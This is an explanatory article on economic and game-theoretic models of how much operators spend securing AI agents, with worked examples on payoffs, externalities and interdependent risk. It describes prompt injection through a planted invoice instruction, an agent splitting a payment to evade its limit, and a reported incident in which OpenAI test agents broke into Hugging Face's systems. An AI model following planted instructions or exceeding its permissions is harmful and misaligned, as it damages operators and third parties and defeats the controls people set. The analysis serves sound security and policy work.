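# Game-theoretic and mechanism-design models of investment in AI agent security

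## What is being protected, who pays, and who bears the loss

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. An agent's operator, the firm or person that deploys it, sets its permissions and decides how much to spend on keeping it from doing harm. When the operator spends too little, part of the damage falls on people who had no say in that decision. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it offers models of how much operators will spend when others bear part of the damage. Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for a mechanism, a set of rules and payments, that leads self-interested parties to bring it about.

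Most of these models come from the economics of ordinary computer security. That field took shape around 2000, when the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that a security technology should let the party at risk invest to limit the risk, because otherwise its designers are relying on altruism. Models of AI agents date mainly from 2026. Most are preprints, and few have been tested against data from real operators.

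### A purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent that reads the accounts department's e-mail, matches invoices to orders and pays suppliers. One e-mail looks like a routine invoice but contains a line telling the agent to use a new bank account. If the agent follows the instruction, the money goes to a thief, and a supplier with a genuine invoice waits for payment. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads.

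The manufacturer can buy several kinds of protection. It can restrict the agent's permissions so that the agent can pay only suppliers already on file, and no more than $5,000 at a time. It can hire testers to send the agent malicious invoices before attackers do. It can monitor payments as the agent makes them, or have a clerk approve the large ones. It can also prepare for failure by setting up a quick way to cut off the agent's access and an arrangement with the bank for recalling transfers. Some of the cost is lost labor savings, because a clerk who approves every payment does much of the work that the firm bought the agent to take over.

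Security investment is spending that lowers the probability of a harmful agent failure or the loss it causes. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss. If the agent has a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, and halving either number cuts it by $5,000. Testing mostly lowers the probability, while a cap on payments mostly limits the size of the loss.

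*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi 2026, preprint) treats these two margins separately. Monitoring, threat detection, incident response and the enforcement of access controls lower the probability of a breach. The firm's existing architecture, meaning its privilege boundaries and data separation, determines how much damage a breach can do. Choi writes the probability as α/(α + d), where α is how widely the firm deploys AI and d is its security spending, and assumes that damage grows in proportion to α. An operator that doubles both deployment and spending faces the same probability of a breach but twice the damage. Choi assumes the formula rather than estimating it from data on breaches. Applied to the purchasing example, it implies that deciding to hand over more work is also a security decision.

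### The parties

| Party | What it decides | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: deploys the agent | Permissions, protection, how much work to delegate | Money, repair costs, customers |
| Provider: develops the underlying model and sells access to it | Training, safeguards, price | Sales, reputation, lawsuits |
| Tool supplier: runs software or a data service that the agent connects to | Security of its own product | Contracts, reputation |
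| User: gives the agent its tasks | What to ask for and which data to share | Private data, money |
| Third party: has no dealings with the agent | Only its own defences | Whatever the agent damages |
| Attacker | Whom to attack, how, and with how much effort | Time, money, liberty |
| Insurer | Premiums and conditions of cover | The claims it pays |
| Regulator | Standards, inspections, penalties | Public trust |

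One company can hold two of these roles. An operator's risk also depends partly on companies it does not control. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) summarises a study of 602 organisations that had data breaches. Of the breaches that targeted AI models or applications, 27% came through compromised software interfaces, applications or plug-ins, the kind of products a tool supplier provides.

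Firms may also pass losses on to their customers after a breach. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) reports that nearly half of the 600 breached organisations in the previous year's study planned to raise their prices because of the breach, and nearly a third reported increases of 15% or more. The study covered data breaches of every kind, most of which involved no attack on AI, and a planned price rise may recover only part of a loss. But a firm that expects its customers to bear some of its losses has less reason to prevent them.

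### Hijacked agents and overreaching agents

The thief's invoice involves an attacker, but the purchasing agent can also fail without one. Suppose the firm tells the agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. One is for $8,000, so the agent splits the payment in two to stay under its $5,000 limit. The software allows this, although the operator meant to forbid it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, describes a similar case, in which an agent that resolves IT tickets changes a cloud system's configuration without authorisation while trying to fix a problem.

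The models represent both hijackings and bugs as a probability of loss, which may be enough for an operator adding up its expected costs. But a hijacking involves an attacker who responds to defences. If the manufacturer starts to screen the text of its e-mails, the thief can move the instruction into an attached document or target another firm. Fixing a bug in how the agent handles payment limits provokes no such response. Past losses are therefore a better guide to the value of fixing a bug than to the value of defending against hijacking. The difference is less clear with very capable agents, which may search for a way round a barrier to completing their task.

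The probability of loss used in the models also depends on the attacker's persistence, as well as on the success rate of prompt injection, which is the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instruction. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For example, if an agent resists 99 attempts in 100, an attacker who sends it a hundred e-mails has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The chance is higher if the attacker learns from failures, and it can be much lower if the operator notices the first few attempts and shuts the agent off.

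IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) provides a rough measure of the cost of a successful injection. It puts the average loss from prompt-injection incidents at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches in the study. These averages cover only organisations with a breach serious enough to study, so they would overstate the cost of a typical mishap at a small operator.

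### What operators report

Surveys give some idea of how often agents have more access than they need, though the companies that fund these surveys tend to sell products that address the problem. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports that 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, 53% somewhat and 21% strongly. Choi goes too far in citing this figure as the share of organisations that give agents excessive privileges, because it measures only respondents' agreement with a statement. The survey collected online answers from 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Aembit, which sells access management for agents, funded the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

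Baron's figures may also help explain why access is so broad. Forty-three percent of organisations run agents through shared service accounts and 31% let them work under a human user's identity. In both cases, the agent can do everything the account can do. Restricting access takes work. When asked how long it takes to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent, 20% answered four to ten days and 7% more than ten, while 32% did not know. An operator with fifty agents might leave broad access in place after careful calculation, and we cannot tell that operator from a careless one using answers about access alone.

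Overstepping by agents seems to be common too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The alliance collected 445 responses in September and November 2025, and Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey. Only 8% said their agents never exceed permissions. Zenity's chief executive concluded from this that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which does not follow, because the 53% had answered "occasionally or sometimes".

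In a third survey, a higher share of respondents, 65%, reported an incident in the past year (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). That survey had 418 respondents in January 2026 and a different sponsor, Token Security (The Paypers, *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*). Incidents may have become more common over the winter, but different respondents or a looser definition of "incident" would explain the gap just as well.

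IBM sponsors an annual study, conducted by the Ponemon Institute, of organisations that have already suffered a breach, so its percentages do not describe firms in general. In the 2025 study, IBM reported that 13% of these organisations had reported a breach of AI models or applications, and that 97% of that group lacked access controls for AI. In the 2026 study, the figures were roughly one in five and 92%. IBM also reported that only 40% of the whole 2026 sample had such controls, so about 60% lacked them. Organisations that reported AI breaches were therefore more likely to lack access controls, as one would expect. But firms that neglect these controls probably neglect other protections as well, so this comparison is not enough to determine how many breaches the controls would have stopped.

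### The Hugging Face break-in

These surveys mostly record losses to the operators themselves, but in a July 2026 incident the loss fell on a third party. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. OpenAI was both provider and operator, and no outsider had hijacked the agents, so this was a failure of the overreaching kind.

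OpenAI made the decisions. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

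The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also reached the accounts of some other outside parties and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems.

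Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. The company did all this before it knew whose agents were responsible. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face seems to have borne much of that cost itself. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reported in late July that the chief executive was not suing. He had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power so that developers and researchers could build security tools, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed. Even if it had, the computing power would have gone to the field at large and would not have covered Hugging Face's repairs. A public interest law group did sue OpenAI on 29 September, according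 to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that a victim could easily recover its losses. His *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* argues that current American law would require proof that OpenAI or its employees were negligent, and that OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

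### Two firms and a payoff table

OpenAI had its own reasons to prevent the break-in, but it did not automatically have to pay for Hugging Face's clean-up. Economists call such a cost an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others and that the chooser does not count. A small game shows how externalities affect security spending. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices.

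Suppose two firms that trade with each other both run purchasing agents. An unprotected agent causes an expected loss of $20,000 a year to its own operator and another $20,000 to the other firm, for example through false invoices from an address that firm trusts. Protection costs $30,000 and, for simplicity, removes the whole risk. The payoffs below are yearly costs, so lower is better.

| | B protects | B does not protect |
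|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | A: $30,000; B: $30,000 | A: $50,000; B: $20,000 |
| **A does not protect** | A: $20,000; B: $50,000 | A: $40,000; B: $40,000 |

If B protects its agent, A pays $30,000 with protection and $20,000 without. If B does not, A pays $50,000 with protection and $40,000 without. Either way, A saves $10,000 by not protecting its agent. B faces the same costs, so neither firm protects, and together they lose $80,000. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The social optimum, the set of choices that minimises the total cost to all parties, is for both to protect, at $60,000. A firm's lowest possible cost is $20,000, which it reaches by skipping protection while the other firm pays for it. This is free riding, which means benefiting from others' spending without contributing.

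Both firms are already acting rationally, so changing their payoffs would help more than advice. If A had to compensate B for its $20,000 loss, A would face $40,000 in losses and would buy the $30,000 protection. In the preprint *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) applies the same idea to the agents themselves. Graber treats the agents in the Hugging Face incident as the players and asks how to choose what a test scores and discloses so that attacking is no longer an equilibrium. This approach is attractive because it does not require knowing exactly what the agents are like. Graber offers it as one worked example and does not claim that it succeeds in general. In most models of security investment, by contrast, the players are firms and attackers, and the agent is only a source of risk.

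Whether an externality leads to too little protection can depend on the price of protection. In the example, the firms underinvest only when the price is between $20,000 and $40,000, where protection is worth buying for the two firms together but not for the one that pays. At $10,000, each firm would protect its agent for its own sake, and the two would reach the social optimum. At $50,000, protection would cost more than the $40,000 of harm it prevents, so leaving both agents exposed would be best for everybody. The example also assumes that each firm's protection prevents the same amount of harm whatever the other firm does. This no longer holds once a breach can spread from one operator to the next.

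## How much a single operator should spend

The two firms in the payoff table could buy only complete protection or none. Most protection comes in degrees, so an operator has to decide how much to buy. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the best amount for a firm that counts only its own losses. Choi's model extends Gordon and Loeb's by letting the operator also choose how widely to deploy AI.

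### Where spending should stop

Two numbers describe the firm's position. Its vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection. Its potential loss, L, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks in the first place, which the firm cannot influence. Without further spending, the firm expects to lose vL. If it spends z dollars, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z,v), and the net benefit is

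[v − S(z,v)]L − z.

The operator's net benefit from security spending is largest when one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Before that point each extra dollar saves more than it costs, and after it each saves less.

Suppose a thief is certain to target the manufacturer's purchasing agent this year, a planted instruction would work with probability v = 0.6, and a success would cost $1,000,000. Let the probability of a breach after spending z dollars on security be S = v/(az + 1), one of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb use. The constant a measures how effective the spending is. With a = 0.00001, the first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach.

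| Spending | Breach probability | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss | Saved by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $6.00 |
| $50,000 | 40% | $400,000 | $450,000 | $2.67 |
| $100,000 | 30% | $300,000 | $400,000 | $1.50 |
| $144,949 | 24.5% | $244,949 | $389,898 | $1.00 |
| $200,000 | 20% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $0.67 |
| $300,000 | 15% | $150,000 | $450,000 | $0.38 |

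For this formula, the best amount to spend is z = (√(vaL) − 1)/a. Here vaL is 6, so the manufacturer should spend about $145,000, or 24% of its expected loss. It would still have almost a one in four chance of a breach, so a breach alone doesn't show that an operator spent too little. The table also shows that an operator that spends $100,000 or $200,000 ends up only about $10,000 worse off than one that spends the optimal amount.

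If v were 0.1 or less, the first dollar would save no more than a dollar and the manufacturer should add nothing. Under this formula the most vulnerable systems deserve the most money, but that isn't true of every plausible formula. Gordon and Loeb also examine S = v^(az+1), under which protecting a very vulnerable system is extremely expensive. With the same a and a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. An agent that has to read and act on messages from anybody may be above that range. Its operator would then do better to change what the agent is allowed to do, but the model omits that option because spending in it can only reduce vulnerability.

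### The 37% ceiling

For both formulas, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. In the first formula, the denominator (az + 1) can have an exponent of one or more. When the exponent is one, as in the example, the limit is 25%.

The bound depends on how quickly the returns to security spending diminish. Suppose each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the optimum. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of what is left. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so z dollars together must have shrunk the expected loss from vL by a factor of at least e^(z/R). Therefore z is at most R × ln(vL/R), which never exceeds vL/e. Both of the model's original formulas meet the condition. According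 to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 restatement of the model, Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov generalised the bound beyond those two formulas, but it can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold.

In their 2002 paper, Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applied to every function that met their basic assumptions. They assumed that an invulnerable system stays invulnerable, that zero spending changes nothing, and that more spending always lowers the breach probability towards zero, with diminishing returns. Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, but he changed these assumptions, for instance by letting the returns to spending rise before they fall. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found a counterexample that satisfies the original assumptions.

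Willemson starts with S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of complete security and k is greater than 2. With k = 2.1, b = $619,000 and the manufacturer's expected loss still at $600,000, the best amount is about $295,000, or 49% of the expected loss. Complete security breaks the rule that the breach probability never reaches zero, but one can redraw the curve beyond the optimum so that it only approaches zero, without moving the optimum. This method can bring the share arbitrarily close to 50%. If one also drops a technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve, the share can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

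Suppose the purchasing agent takes in text through ten separate channels, each of which accounts for $60,000 of expected loss and costs $55,000 to secure. Securing any one of them is worth the money, so the operator should secure all ten, spending $550,000, or 92% of its expected loss. Each channel secured removes a larger share of the remaining risk, from a tenth for the first to all of it for the last, so the argument for the ceiling does not apply.

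Fixed costs can also push optimal spending above the ceiling. In the original example, suppose the manufacturer must first pay $100,000 for a payment gateway before any other spending has an effect. Protection is still worth buying, because its net saving before subtracting the gateway's cost is about $210,000. Total spending is now $245,000, or 41% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb say that they assume such costs away, and they picture a firm that already has basic security and is considering adding to it. Many operators deploying their first agents do not yet have that basic security.

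The model also assumes that the firm faces a single threat in a single period and is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 the same as a certain loss of $10,000. A small firm that would go bankrupt from the larger loss might reasonably spend more than the model's optimal amount. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason.

The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb both taught, summarised the Gordon-Loeb model as showing that a firm should generally spend only a small fraction of its expected loss. This is too strong as advice for operators of AI agents. Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume either of the original formulas describes a real threat, and an operator rarely knows its expected loss well enough to apply the model's 37% ceiling. Comparing the cost of the next protection with the loss it would prevent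 is sounder and doesn't require the ceiling.

### Choosing how widely to deploy

Choi makes the operator's exposure a choice as well. Write A for deployment (the α of the earlier breach formula) and d, as before, for spending on defence. T is the capability of the AI system. M is the firm's organisational readiness, such as standardised processes and redesigned workflows. L is now an index of how severe a loss would be, not a sum of dollars. The firm's profit is

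(T + M)A − A²/2 − [A/(A + d)] × LAT − d.

The first term is the value of the AI's work. The second is the cost of reorganising the firm around it, which grows faster than deployment. The third is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage, and the last is the cost of defence. Damage rises with capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more authority, meaning wider access to data, more connections to other systems and more power to act alone.

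The operator again spends on defence until the last unit saves one unit of expected loss. This gives

d = A(√(LT) − 1)

as long as LT is greater than 1. Otherwise it spends nothing. The breach probability then comes to 1/√(LT), whatever the level of deployment, because an operator that deploys twice as much also defends twice as much. Defence and the remaining expected loss together cost 2√(LT) − 1 for each unit of deployment. Subtracting that burden from the value of a unit, T + M, leaves T + M + 1 − 2√(LT). Each further unit also costs more to absorb than the last, and at deployment A that extra cost is A. The operator therefore expands until

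A = T + M + 1 − 2√(LT).

Choi assumes that L is less than M + 1, which keeps deployment above zero. The results below are for L = 4 and M = 4.

| Capability T | Value per unit | Security burden per unit | Deployment A | Defence d | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 1/6 |

Raising capability from 1 to 4 halves deployment, although defence rises from 2 to 3. The value of each unit of deployment rises by 3, but its security burden rises by 4. Going from 4 to 9 adds 5 to the value and another 4 to the burden, so deployment returns to 2. Value rises in proportion to capability, while the burden rises only with the square root of capability, because the operator adds defence as the potential damage grows. The two grow at the same rate when T = L, where deployment is lowest. Choi calls the fall before that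 point a deployment paradox, which occurs only if L is greater than 1.

The fall also affects which system a firm buys. Under the best choices, profit equals A²/2, so it is 2 at T = 1, drops to 0.5 at T = 4 and returns to 2 at T = 9. An operator that already has the system with T = 1 would turn down every upgrade with a capability below 9, even though profit rises with capability between 4 and 9.

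Choi treats deployment and defence as normalised intensities, so these numbers are not estimates, and a defence of 3 does not correspond to any particular budget. The paper also compares industries by setting L = 1 at the global average cost of a data breach in 2024 and scaling each industry from there. Healthcare gets an L of 2.00 and retail 0.71, so in the model the paradox occurs in healthcare but not in retail. But setting the average to 1 is a convention, and Choi acknowledges that where the thresholds fall depends on it. The figures rank industries by breach cost but do not show that any hospital has cut back its use of AI because the models improved.

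### Does a more capable agent need more authority?

The paradox depends on the assumption that authority grows with capability, which seems reasonable. A system that can only draft payment requests needs little access, while one that can handle supplier disputes is most useful if it can read contracts, change orders and issue refunds. Managers may also widen permissions once they see an agent perform well.

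However, there is little direct evidence for this assumption. The surveys suggest that many agents have more access than they need, but they do not compare more and less capable agents. Choi concedes that no existing dataset records how authority varies with capability, and presents the assumption as a description of the firms the model covers.

The strength of the link matters as much as its existence. In an appendix, Choi replaces T in the damage term with T^γ, where γ measures how quickly authority rises with capability. At γ = 1 this is the original model. At γ = 0 authority does not depend on capability at all. Keeping L = 4 and M = 4, deployment becomes:

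| Capability T | Authority grows in proportion (γ = 1) | Authority grows with the square root (γ = ½) | Authority stays fixed (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 | 7.1 | 10 |

The last column corresponds to least-privilege design, which gives an agent access only to the data and actions its task requires. The paradox disappears there, and also in the middle column over this range. So for the paradox to arise in this example, the authority firms give stronger systems has to grow nearly as fast as capability, rather than just somewhat, or losses have to be more severe.

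The last column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that narrow permissions don't reduce the amount of useful work done. Still, an operator that can run the new model with the old permissions should usually do about as well as before. The paradox is better understood as a problem for firms that cannot set permissions finely than as a result of capability itself.

Two complications point in opposite directions. A more capable agent might do more damage with the same permissions, for example by finding a way around a limit that stopped its predecessor. Damage would then rise with capability even under a careful operator. But a more capable system might also be harder to trick or better at detecting attacks, and Choi leaves out the possibility that AI improves a firm's defences.

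Choi proposes testing the paradox by comparing how firms in sectors with high and low breach losses respond to better AI, using separate measures of capability, authority and the quality of controls. If firms with high losses and weak controls kept expanding deployment as capability improved, the paradox would not describe them.

### Authority as a choice of its own

An operator can decide whether to grant a permission by weighing its benefit against the extra risk. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to measures that change both the probability of a breach and the loss, as narrower permissions often do.

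The purchasing agent example shows how to price wider permissions, even if they change only the potential loss. Suppose tighter payment limits would cut that loss from $1,000,000 to $500,000. The optimal spending on other protection would then fall from about $145,000 to $73,000, and the total of spending and expected loss would fall from about $389,900 to $246,400. The wider permissions are therefore worth granting only if they save the firm at least $143,500 a year in labour. An operator that compared only the prevention budgets would see a difference of $72,000 and grant too much authority.

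In Choi's original model, where a single number represents both authority and capability, an operator choosing from a range of authority levels would always pick the lowest or the highest, because profit either rises throughout the range, falls throughout it, or is lowest somewhere in the middle. This result seems to come from the formula's assumption that every increase in authority is equally useful. In practice, the first permissions are often the most valuable. Letting an agent pay regular suppliers may save most of a clerk's time, while letting it add new suppliers may save little more and create most of the risk. An operator in that position should grant only some of the available authority. Choi also sketches a version with two kinds of application, in which firms with poor containment move AI towards uses that need little authority.

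Containment takes longer to change than a single agent's permissions. Separating data and rebuilding privilege boundaries lowers L for the whole firm, and at T = 4, reducing L from 4 to 1 would raise deployment from 1 to 5. But if this work gets steeply more expensive as it progresses, an operator may rationally leave some of it undone. Choi calls the unfinished work "rational security debt". It is rational only for the operator, because the calculation excludes the harm a breach would do to others.

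### When outsiders bear part of the loss

Suppose a breach costs other people 56.25 cents for every dollar the operator loses. A planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who counts everyone's losses, would treat the manufacturer's potential loss as $1,562,500 instead of $1,000,000. In the first example, the best spending would rise from about $145,000 to $206,000.

*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) puts this increase at no more than 37% of the expected loss to outsiders. Here the increase is 18%, but it can exceed the limit in other cases, even with the same formula. An operator whose own expected loss is $100,000 should spend nothing, because its first dollar saves only a dollar. If outsiders stand to lose another $50,000, the planner would spend about $22,500, which is 45% of the outsiders' expected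 loss. The 37% limit holds for total spending as a share of everyone's combined expected loss, but only for functions that satisfy the earlier condition.

When the operator also chooses how much to deploy, counting outside losses can reduce total spending on defence. Choi's planner solves the operator's problem with L replaced by (1 + e)L, where e is now the outside loss per unit of the operator's own loss, not the base of logarithms. With L = 4, M = 4, T = 1 and e = 0.5625, the operator deploys 2 and spends 2 on defence, while the planner would deploy 1 and spend 1.5. The planner spends less in total but gives each unit of deployment 50% more protection. A security budget alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an operator is protecting outsiders enough, because a large budget may accompany too much deployment.

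At T = 4 and T = 9, the planner would not deploy at all, while the operator chooses 1 and 2 respectively. Even at T = 1, the operator's choice does more harm than good, because it earns the operator a profit of 2 while outsiders can expect to lose 2.25.

A regulator may be able to limit deployment without being able to dictate how well the operator defends it. In this case, Choi finds that the regulator should set deployment at

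T + M + 1 − (2 + e)√(LT),

or zero if that is negative. For T = 1 this is 0.875, which is below the planner's choice of 1. The operator still buys only the protection that pays for itself, so each unit of deployment exposes outsiders to more risk than it would under the planner, and the regulator has to allow fewer units. The net benefit to everyone is about 0.38, compared with 0.5 under the planner and a loss of 0.25 if nobody intervenes.

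## Two operators whose breaches can spread

Choi's planner treats the harm to outsiders as a fixed multiple of the operator's own loss. But many of those outsiders run agents themselves, and then each operator's risk depends partly on what the other has spent on security. Economists call this interdependent security. The standard model, from Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002), is built around airlines. An airline could screen the bags its own passengers checked in, but almost none screened bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had travelled from Malta through Frankfurt before reaching the flight in London.

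Agents that exchange messages create a similar problem. Suppose the manufacturer and one of its suppliers each run an agent, and the two agents agree on orders and settle invoices directly. The manufacturer screens e-mails from strangers, but its agent trusts whatever the supplier's agent sends. An attacker who hijacks the supplier's agent can use it to send the manufacturer's agent a planted instruction.

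### The four outcomes

The model has two operators, A and B. Each either pays c for protection or goes unprotected. An unprotected operator has a probability p of a direct attack that costs it L. Protection stops all direct attacks, so a protected operator never passes on a breach. Protection does not stop a breach arriving from the other operator, which happens with probability q if that operator is unprotected. An operator can lose L only once, however many breaches reach it.

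In this example, L = $1,000,000, p = 0.2 and q = 0.1. The probabilities are Kunreuther and Heal's, but the loss is larger than theirs. A's expected yearly costs are below, and B's are symmetric.

| | A's cost | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both protect | c | c |
| Only A protects | c + qL | c + $100,000 |
| Only B protects | pL | $200,000 |
| Neither protects | pL + (1 − p)qL | $280,000 |

The last row includes the factor (1 − p) because a breach that spreads from B adds to A's losses only if a direct attack hasn't already caused them.

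If B protects, A should protect whenever c is below pL, or $200,000. If B doesn't, A compares c + $100,000 with $280,000 and should protect only when c is below pL(1 − q), or $180,000. The $20,000 gap comes from the 2% chance that A would suffer both breaches, in which case stopping the direct attack wouldn't prevent the $1,000,000 loss.

| Price of protection | What the operators do | What would cost them least together |
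|---|---|---|
| Below $180,000 | Both protect | Both protect |
| $180,000 to $200,000 | Both protect, or neither does | Both protect |
| $200,000 to $280,000 | Neither protects | Both protect |
| Above $280,000 | Neither protects | Neither protects |

Two operators with the same costs always end up making the same choice, but operators with different costs may not. If protection costs A $210,000 and B $170,000, B protects and A doesn't. B's total expected cost is then $270,000, including the risk it still faces from A, while A's is $200,000. Kunreuther and Heal show that the two protection costs must differ by at least pqL, here $20,000, for only one operator to protect.

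### Coordination failure and the prisoner's dilemma

When protection costs $190,000, each operator is better off doing whatever the other does. If both protect, each pays $190,000 and would pay $200,000 by stopping. If neither protects, each pays $280,000 and would pay $290,000 by protecting alone. Both prefer the first outcome, but if they start in the second, neither has a reason to begin protecting alone. This is a coordination problem, so each operator's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At $190,000, A should protect if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. At $195,000, A needs to be at least 75% sure.

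Each operator may therefore need only an assurance that the other will buy protection. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could require its members to have protection, as the airlines' association might have done for baggage screening. A binding contract between the manufacturer and its supplier would also work. Alternatively, a subsidy to B alone of slightly more than $10,000 makes protection B's cheapest option whatever A does, and A then buys protection without a subsidy. The subsidy can stop once both are protected, since neither gains by dropping its protection.

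If protection costs $240,000, assuring A that B will protect doesn't change A's choice. If A is certain that B will protect, A pays $200,000 without protection and $240,000 with it. If A is certain that B won't, A pays $280,000 without protection and $340,000 with it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the first payoff table. Each operator does better without protection whatever the other does, although both would gain if both protected. A rule could require protection, or a fine of more than $60,000 for going without it would make protection cheaper in every case.

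Operators that trade year after year can sustain joint protection if each will drop its own when the other does. If protection costs $240,000, A saves $40,000 in the year it drops it. If B then drops its own for good, A is $40,000 worse off in every later year than it would have been under joint protection. A therefore does better to keep its protection as long as it values a dollar next year at more than half a dollar now. This works only if B notices that A has dropped its protection. An unprotected A passes a breach to B in only one year out of ten, so B can infer little from a year without one.

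Assurance costs less than fines or subsidies, so it matters which problem the operators have. They face a coordination problem over a range of prices pqL wide and a prisoner's dilemma over a range (1 − p)qL wide. The second range is four times as wide as the first in the example, and would be 49 times as wide if p were 0.02. A promise to protect will therefore seldom solve the problem for two operators that rarely suffer breaches. Coordination matters more in large networks, because one operator's protection becomes nearly worthless when many connected operators have none.

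### Tipping

With more than two operators, one operator's investment in security may lead the rest to invest too. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping, a term they take from the economist Thomas Schelling. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to parties with different costs and risks, and gives a three-computer example that also applies to AI agents.

Suppose A and B are small firms and C is a large payments platform whose agent deals with both. A and B each have a 10% chance of a direct breach that would spread to the other two. C has a 50% chance of a breach that spreads. A loss is again $1,000,000, and protection costs A and B $85,000 each.

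When nobody protects, A has a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) of escaping breaches that spread from B and C. Protection removes A's 10% direct risk, but that helps only when no breach spreads from the others, so it is worth $45,000 to A. Once C protects, A's chance of escaping rises to 90% and protection is worth $90,000, more than its price. The same is true for B, so B protects too. The expected cost to A and B falls from $595,000 each to $85,000 each. They could afford to pay much of C's bill, although each would prefer the other to pay it.

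The change can also spread one operator at a time, which Heal and Kunreuther call cascading. If protection costs B $95,000, C's decision to protect is enough for A to follow, but not B. Once A and C both protect, protection is worth $100,000 to B, so B protects too.

When a breach at one party is equally likely to reach every other, the smallest group able to tip the rest consists of the parties that impose the greatest expected harm on others. Under the later general model in Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security*, this group is also the cheapest to win over. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore do better to start with a few heavily connected platforms than to spread the money evenly. Tipping, like assurance, does not work if protection costs too much. If it cost A and B $105,000, they would stay unprotected even with no risk from anyone else.

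### How well the assumptions fit agents

Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second breach adds no damage to the first. That fits a plane that can explode only once, a firm that a single breach would bankrupt, or a secret that loses its value on the first leak. It fits the purchasing agent badly, because two fraudulent payments cost twice as much as one. If losses add up, protection saves A $200,000 whatever B does. The coordination problem then disappears, and the prisoner's dilemma covers protection costs from $200,000 to $300,000. Payments or rules are therefore more likely to be needed against theft, while assurance is more useful against one-off disasters.

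The formula for the case where neither protects also treats the two breaches as independent, but agents built on the same model may fall for the same planted instruction. In the extreme case, B passes a breach to A only in years when A would have been breached directly anyway. Two unprotected operators would then lose only $200,000 each, and A would protect alone only if protection cost less than $100,000. Every price from $100,000 to $200,000 would create a coordination problem, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. The overlap between attacks on different operators may matter as much as how common the attacks are.

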